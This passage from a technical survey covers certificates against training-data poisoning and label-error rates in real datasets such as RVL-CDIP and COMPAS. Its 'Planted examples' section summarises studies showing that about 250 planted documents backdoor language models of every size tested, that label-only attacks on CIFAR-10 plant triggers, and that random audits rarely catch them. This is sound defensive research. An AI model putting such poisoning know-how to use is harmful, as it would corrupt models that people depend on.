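The certificates so far depend on knowing how the learner works. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the learner produces a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and a constant and predicts from the sign of the sum. It looks for the smallest number of label changes that would let a linear classifier fit all the resulting training labels and give the new case a chosen label. The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset.

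The proof turns a problem about networks into a training set. In the vertex cover problem, one looks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Gupta and colleagues construct the data as follows:

- Each point becomes a training example with a single feature of its own set to 1 and a negative label.
- Each link becomes an example with the features of both its end points set to 1, plus one extra feature shared by all links, and a positive label.
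- The new case has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

Suppose for now that the classifier has no constant. Making the new case negative requires a negative weight on the extra feature. A link can then stay positive only if at least one of its end points has a positive weight, which requires changing that point's label. Changing a link's label directly is no better than changing the label of one of its end points. The minimum number of label changes therefore equals the size of the smallest cover.

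As printed, the construction fails when the classifier has a constant, which the paper's definition allows. If all the weights are 1 and the constant is −2, examples with one feature score −1 and those with three score 1. This classifier fits every label and makes the new case negative with no changes. The proof can be repaired by adding copies of a positively labelled example with no features, one more copy than there are points in the network. A negative constant would then require changing every copy, which takes more changes than changing every point, so the result still holds.

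The fast exact methods for regression and support vector machines do not conflict with this result, because they deal with one known learner whose weights on the labels stay fixed. Here the attacker in effect chooses the classifier as well as the labels.

Since an exact answer takes too long to compute, Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly with an integer program, and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the new case with the chosen label, train a classifier, and count the original labels it gets wrong.

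The two bounds are often far apart. In a task of distinguishing handwritten fours from zeros, with 1,404 training examples, the upper bound averaged 10.8 changes and the lower bound 0.03. One picture of a zero could be classified as a four after two changes. On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the upper bound averaged 2,542 changes and the lower bound 87, though it was zero for at least half of the test cases.

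Neither bound directly shows what a real learner would do. When Gupta and colleagues made the label changes behind the upper bound and retrained, the new case received the chosen label only 17% of the time on the digits and 33% of the time on the census data. The lower bound is a certificate only for a learner that fits all its training labels, and it can be too high for other learners. It counts every training label that the classifier disagrees with, but most linear learners tolerate some disagreement. If a classifier trained on the recorded data gets 1,000 labels wrong and already gives the new case the chosen label, the attacker needs no changes, yet the lower bound could be in the hundreds.

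### Random relabeling

Randomized smoothing changes the learner so that no single training label can affect its predictions much. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) applied it to label flips. They imagine changing each training label at random with probability q and training a classifier on every relabeling that could result. The smoothed prediction is the label that such a classifier is most likely to output.

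The analyst bounds a probability instead of a proportion of rows. Suppose there are two labels, and random relabeling flips each training label independently with probability q, where q is below one half. Let p be the probability that the learner then predicts the losing label. If somebody flips one label before the random changes, any particular relabeling becomes at most (1 − q)/q times as likely. With q = 0.1, that factor is 9. If p = 0.001, two flips can raise it to at most 81 × 0.001 = 0.081, which is still below one half, so they cannot change the prediction.

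Three flips might change the prediction. The learner might predict the losing label only when the random changes alter three particular labels, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. If an attacker flips those three labels in advance, the learner predicts the losing label whenever the random changes leave all three alone, which has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729. Therefore, no method that uses only p and q can certify more than two flips here.

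The formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, as *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* gives it, certifies r flips if

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))].

For q = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 1.57, so the formula certifies only one flip. The formula is sound but not tight. More noise makes each flip matter less, but it also makes the vote less decisive. If raising q to 0.4 also raised p to 0.1, the formula would certify six flips.

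Estimating p usually means training many models. For linear regression, Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by computing an upper bound on p directly.

### Corrupted features and labels together

Certificates must be broader when an attacker can alter features as well as labels. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) considers an attacker who can corrupt a limited number of training examples, changing each one's features by a limited distance and possibly its label. The attacker may also alter the new case, as in a backdoor attack, where a pattern planted in the training data later triggers a chosen prediction. The number of examples stays fixed, so the framework does not directly cover missing or fabricated rows.

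The method trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data with noise added to the features and sometimes to the labels. It certifies their vote by bounding how far the corruption could shift the distribution of these noisy samples. An f-divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions, and the choice of f determines which measure it is.

Total variation, the simplest distance, gives the margin rule again. If the corruption shifts the distribution by at most τ, the winner's vote share falls by at most τ and any rival's rises by at most τ, so a lead of more than 2τ is safe.

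For example, suppose 50 of 10,000 training examples are corrupted and each model trains on 100 random draws. The chance that a sample contains at least one corrupted example is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

so without noise the winner needs a lead of about 0.79. Now suppose the attacker can move each example's features only by a distance of 0.5, and the training procedure adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise partly hides the change. Averaging over the possible numbers of corrupted examples in a sample gives τ ≈ 0.16, and a lead of 0.33 is enough.

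Other measures give sharper results. Hockey-stick divergences, for example, can give the best certificate possible from the vote shares alone if calculated exactly. The framework's main advantage is that the bounds for sampling, feature noise and label noise combine by general rules, so a new mixture of faults doesn't require a new proof.

On MNIST images of ones and sevens, Rose and Oprea tested backdoor attacks that could change each corrupted training image and the test image by a distance of up to 1. With 2% of the training images corrupted, they certified correct predictions for more than 45% of test images. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the full training set without sampling, was no longer useful above 0.5% corruption. When the attacker could also change labels, adding label noise helped only in tasks with two classes. For ones and sevens, strong noise on both features and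 labels extended the certificates to attacks corrupting 3.5% of the training set.

The benefit nearly disappears if the attacker can make large changes. On MNIST, the certificates were hardly better than those from random sampling alone once features could move by a distance of 2. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST test and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Because they estimate the vote shares from a finite number of models, their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

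### Comparing the certificates

A percentage certified by one method doesn't apply to another. Ensembles and smoothing certify a new predictor that replaces the original, so their results don't cover a model already trained in the usual way. Methods also differ in the corruption they allow. For instance, 2% wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 2% slightly altered images on MNIST are different threats.

| Method | Allowed corruption | Does it alter the learner? | Is the answer exact? |
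|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (Antidote-P) | missing, flipped and fabricated rows | no | no, it can miss safe predictions |
| Nearest neighbours, by counting labels | missing, flipped and fabricated rows | no | yes, if the number of neighbours is fixed |
| Levine and Feizi's ensembles | added, deleted and flipped rows | yes, many models vote | no |
| EnsembleCert with wide networks | flips | yes, many models vote | yes for two labels, nearly for more |
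| Least squares (Meyer and colleagues) | wrong labels, including numbers | no | yes |
| LabelCert | flips | no, but it assumes infinite width | yes, for a few hundred examples |
| ScaLabelCert with a small C | flips | it restricts regularization and assumes infinite width | yes |
| Unknown linear classifier (Gupta and colleagues) | flips | no | no, it gives a lower and an upper bound |
| Randomized smoothing of labels | flips | yes, it averages over random labels | no |
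| f-divergence framework (Rose and Oprea) | changed features, labels and test case | yes, it uses random samples and noise | no, and it holds with 99.9% confidence |

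## How much corruption real datasets contain

A certificate that allows for 1% wrong labels proves nothing about a dataset in which 10% are wrong, so whoever sets the budgets needs to know how many faults real datasets contain. There is a good deal of evidence about wrong labels but less about missing or fabricated ones, and much of that comes from a single processing error and from attacks that researchers staged.

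### Wrong labels

One way to estimate how many labels are wrong is to have people relabel a random sample. Another is confident learning, which trains a model on the suspect labels and flags a held-out example as a likely error if the model confidently predicts a label other than the recorded one. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used this method to audit ten test sets and estimated that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong, as cited in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026). *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) notes that such errors can change how models rank.

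Certificates against poisoning depend on training labels, which people check less often. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a review of all 400,000 scanned pages in a dataset for classifying documents, 320,000 of which are for training. The dataset's creators had never defined its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach first had to write definitions. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years comparing every page with them, and the project lead checked every doubtful case. They judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong:

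| Finding | Share of pages | Corresponding fault |
|---|---|---|
| No category fits | 5.17% | fabricated, since the page should not be in the dataset |
| A different category is right | 3.84% | flipped |
| The recorded category fits, but so does another | 1.49% | none of the three |

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a relabeling of 625 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, that found about 5% of the images fit none of the available classes.

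Error rates in RVL-CDIP vary widely by class. Reviewers rejected 31.3% of the labels on letters but 1.5% of those on résumés. A percentage for the whole file can therefore be far too low for one class or one leaf of a tree. At the overall rate of 10.5%, the 25,000 letters would have about 2,600 errors, but they had about 7,800. It is safer to convert the percentage into a number of wrongly labelled rows for the whole file and allow for all of them being in the same leaf.

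The counts also show that real errors can be far from the worst case. Each category has 25,000 pages, or 6.25% of the file. If we remove the pages that fit no category and relabel the misplaced ones, letters fall to about 5.0% and memos rise to about 7.2%, mainly because 3,253 pages labeled as letters were memos. Other errors largely cancel out. For example, 1,846 pages labeled as invoices were budgets, while 1,499 labeled as budgets were invoices. But if we knew only the totals, about 15,400 flipped and 20,700 fabricated pages, we could conclude only that each category's share was between 0 and 10.6%.

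Confident learning would have given budgets much too small. On the test pages, where the review found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful, Larson and Leach obtained estimates between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the model. The most accurate model gave the lowest estimate. The method assumes that errors are rare, but here they were common and followed consistent patterns, so the models learned to make the same mistakes and the method missed many of them.

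The problem is worse if the model has already trained on the examples being checked. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) points out that a model that has fitted a wrong label also predicts it, so checks based on the model's confidence may miss the error. The paper proposes another way to estimate the number of errors from a trained model and its training set. But any such estimate is a best guess, and a budget has to be an upper limit.

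An error rate also doesn't carry over to a selected part of the data. The creators of ImageNet-Hard kept only images that a particular model misclassified in all 324 crops they tried. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Mislabeled images are especially likely to pass such a filter, because even a correct prediction won't match the label.

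### From an audited sample to a budget

A random sample can give an upper limit, though only with a stated level of confidence. Suppose a file has 10,000 messages, and reviewers check 500 of them at random and find ten wrong labels. Serfling's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for samples drawn without replacement, says with 95% confidence that the share of wrong labels in the file is at most

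10/500 + √[ln 20 × (1 − 499/10,000)/(2 × 500)] ≈ 0.020 + 0.053 = 0.073.

The budget for flips is then l = 733. After the reviewers correct the ten errors, up to 723 could remain, all among the 9,500 unchecked messages. The inequality is easy to use but gives a loose limit when errors are rare. Using the binomial distribution lowers the limit from 733 to about 340.

The 95% means that if people ran many such audits, at most 5% would produce a budget that was too small. This risk doesn't grow with the number of predictions, because if the budget is right, every certificate that relies on it holds.

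Justifying a very small corruption budget requires checking many labels. If K labels in a file of N are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is at most (1 − n/N)^K. The COMPAS training set in the decision-tree experiments has 4,629 rows. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of its labels are wrong, reviewers would have to check about 290 rows and find no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, which is four rows, they would have to check about 2,090 rows, or 45% of the file, and again find none.

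Lin and colleagues reduce the number of records an auditor must check by sampling more heavily where errors are likely to be common or hard to predict. Their method divides the records into groups, predicts the error rate in each, and uses the predictions to choose which group to sample next. It weights each result to correct for the unequal chances of selection, so the audit remains valid when the predictions are poor, though it takes longer. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the method typically needed 603 expert reviews to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence, compared with 4,154 using Serfling's inequality. The auditor can also stop at any time without losing the guarantee, whereas the formula for a fixed sample loses its guarantee if the auditor keeps checking until the answer looks good.

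A confidence limit accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. In an earlier study, Larson and Leach's group sampled 16,000 of the RVL-CDIP training pages and estimated that 8.1% had wrong labels, excluding pages that fit several categories. The full review put the figure at 8.97%. That difference is about twice the sampling error, and Larson and Leach suggest that reviewers who see a whole category notice problems they would miss in a sample. Lin and colleagues treat the experts' labels as correct but acknowledge that experts can be wrong. A careful analyst would therefore set the budget somewhat above the confidence limit.

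### Records wrongly kept in the COMPAS data

Checking labels can miss a large fault in a dataset. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had assessed with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The records of new arrests ended on 1 April 2016, so the file on reoffending within two years should have included only people assessed by 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied this cutoff only to people who had not reoffended, so the file kept 998 reoffenders assessed after that date.

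| Two-year file | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3,251 | 3,963 | 7,214 | 45.1% |
| Corrected | 2,253 | 3,963 | 6,216 | 36.2% |

These were real people, but their records should not have been in the file, so they count as fabricated examples. Covering the error would have taken a budget of k = 998, or 13.8% of the file. The formula for fabricated examples then gives

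2,253/6,216 to 3,251/6,216, or 36.2% to 52.3%.

The corrected share is exactly at the lower end because every surplus record had the same label. An ordinary programming mistake produced this worst case, so worst-case bounds are not always too pessimistic.

Meyer and colleagues tested budgets between 0.05% and 1% of the COMPAS training data for most kinds of fault. Their tests with fabricated rows split the budget equally between fabricated and missing rows, so they allowed for at most 0.5% fabricated rows. The real error was nearly 28 times that limit. Even a budget of 1% of ProPublica's file would have given an interval of only 44.5% to 45.5%. One test went up to 10.8%, but it covered only wrong labels on Black people recorded as reoffending.

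Relabeling a sample would not have exposed the error, since the 998 people had been arrested again within two years. Barenstein found it by plotting the records by assessment date, which showed that everyone assessed after the cutoff was a reoffender. By then, researchers had been using the data for about three years. Even the company behind COMPAS missed the error when it published a rebuttal of ProPublica's analysis.

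The correction lowers the share of Black defendants who reoffended from 51% to 43%, so the majority prediction of a leaf containing exactly this group would change. It did not affect ProPublica's best-known finding, which concerned the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who had received a medium or high risk score. That rate was 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for White defendants in both versions of the file, because the surplus records were all of reoffenders.

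Barenstein's correction does not show how many COMPAS labels are wrong. The labels record arrests, so checking the file cannot reveal who committed a crime without being caught.

### Planted examples

Staged attacks show how few examples an attacker needs, but not how many planted examples real datasets contain. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor meant to disrupt the model's output whenever a trigger appeared in the input. The backdoor worked reliably with 250 planted documents at every model size, but not with 100.

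The larger models trained on much more clean text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A budget for this kind of attack should therefore be a number of documents, since a percentage that looks negligible may still be enough. A bound on proportions can also be almost exact and still give no information about the backdoor. For example, if the documents are of ordinary length, removing 250 of them would hardly change the share of documents in English.

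Random checks are unlikely to find as few as 250 planted documents in a large collection. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, reviewers would have to read about 1.2% of the collection, or 1.2 million documents out of 100 million. They would also have to recognize the planted document when they read it.

An attacker can also install a backdoor by changing only labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduce an attack called FLIP (not the FLIP of Meyer and colleagues) that changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, or 3%. In their main test, the trigger was a faint wave pattern. A network trained on the altered labels classified 99.7% of the test images carrying it as the attacker wanted, while its accuracy on normal images fell by about three percentage points. When the trigger was a small patch in the corner instead, the success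 rate was 32.4%, although the attack's inventors had reported 99.9%.

This attack changes the class proportions. When the goal was to make the network classify dogs as cats, 1,499 of the 1,500 changed images received the label "cat". CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so the share of cats rises from 10% to about 13%. Someone who knew that the classes should be equal would notice, but most datasets have no known shares to compare with. An interval with a budget of 3% would include the clean share of 10%, but it would not show that the network now responds to a hidden trigger.

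As with confident learning, a model trained on the suspect labels is poor at checking them. Dey and Islam compared each image's label with those of similar images. When they measured similarity with the poisoned network, changed labels looked more suspicious than unchanged ones only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With a network not trained on the labels, the figure was 97%.

Even good detection doesn't reduce the budget to zero. In three of the four tests, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained after Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network. In the fourth, the clean-up removed the backdoor but deleted about 6% of the training set. Only 3% of the labels were wrong, so at least about half of the deleted images must have been sound, and anyone using the cleaned file would have to treat those as missing.

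### Accuracy with many wrong labels

Random errors can lower accuracy while leaving the class proportions almost unchanged. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Dataset and learner | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
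|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each of the ten classes loses about as many labels as it gains, so a class with 10% of the images keeps about 10% of the labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the worst-case interval for that class's share of the images would run from 0 to 30%.

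The study used only 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images per dataset and a single random seed, so differences of less than a point mean little. The same authors also planted backdoors by altering images and labels together. The backdoors worked on at least 96.7% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on normal images fell by at most 3.3 points. Good accuracy on a clean test set is therefore weak evidence that the training data are sound.

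### When nobody knows the budget

Certificates can be useful even if nobody knows the true budgets. An analyst can report the largest budget under which a conclusion still holds and let readers judge whether the real faults could exceed it. For the 100 messages, the margin rule shows that spam stays ahead as long as 2l + m + k is below 20, and the analyst can report this without knowing the real number of faults.

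The COMPAS data show the limits of this reply. Suppose somebody had used the published file to claim that at least 40% of defendants reoffend within two years. The claim would hold after removing any 609 records, or 8.4% of the file, since 2,642/6,605 is exactly 0.4. In fact, 998 records needed to be removed, though many readers would have found a margin of 609 reassuring.

So reporting the largest budget keeps a certificate from being empty, but the certificate is reassuring only if independent evidence shows that the data contain fewer faults than that budget allows. A prediction that holds with up to 1% wrong labels deserves little confidence unless somebody has checked the data, because the audits above found error rates of 3.3% and 10.5%. A conclusion that holds with up to 30% wrong labels is much safer, at least against mislabeling.

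Calculating the largest budget first also shows how many labels to check. If a conclusion about 10,000 messages survives 300 wrong labels, checking 100 randomly chosen messages and finding no errors is enough to support it with 95% confidence. If reviewers find errors, they will need a larger sample, which may show that the conclusion is unsafe.
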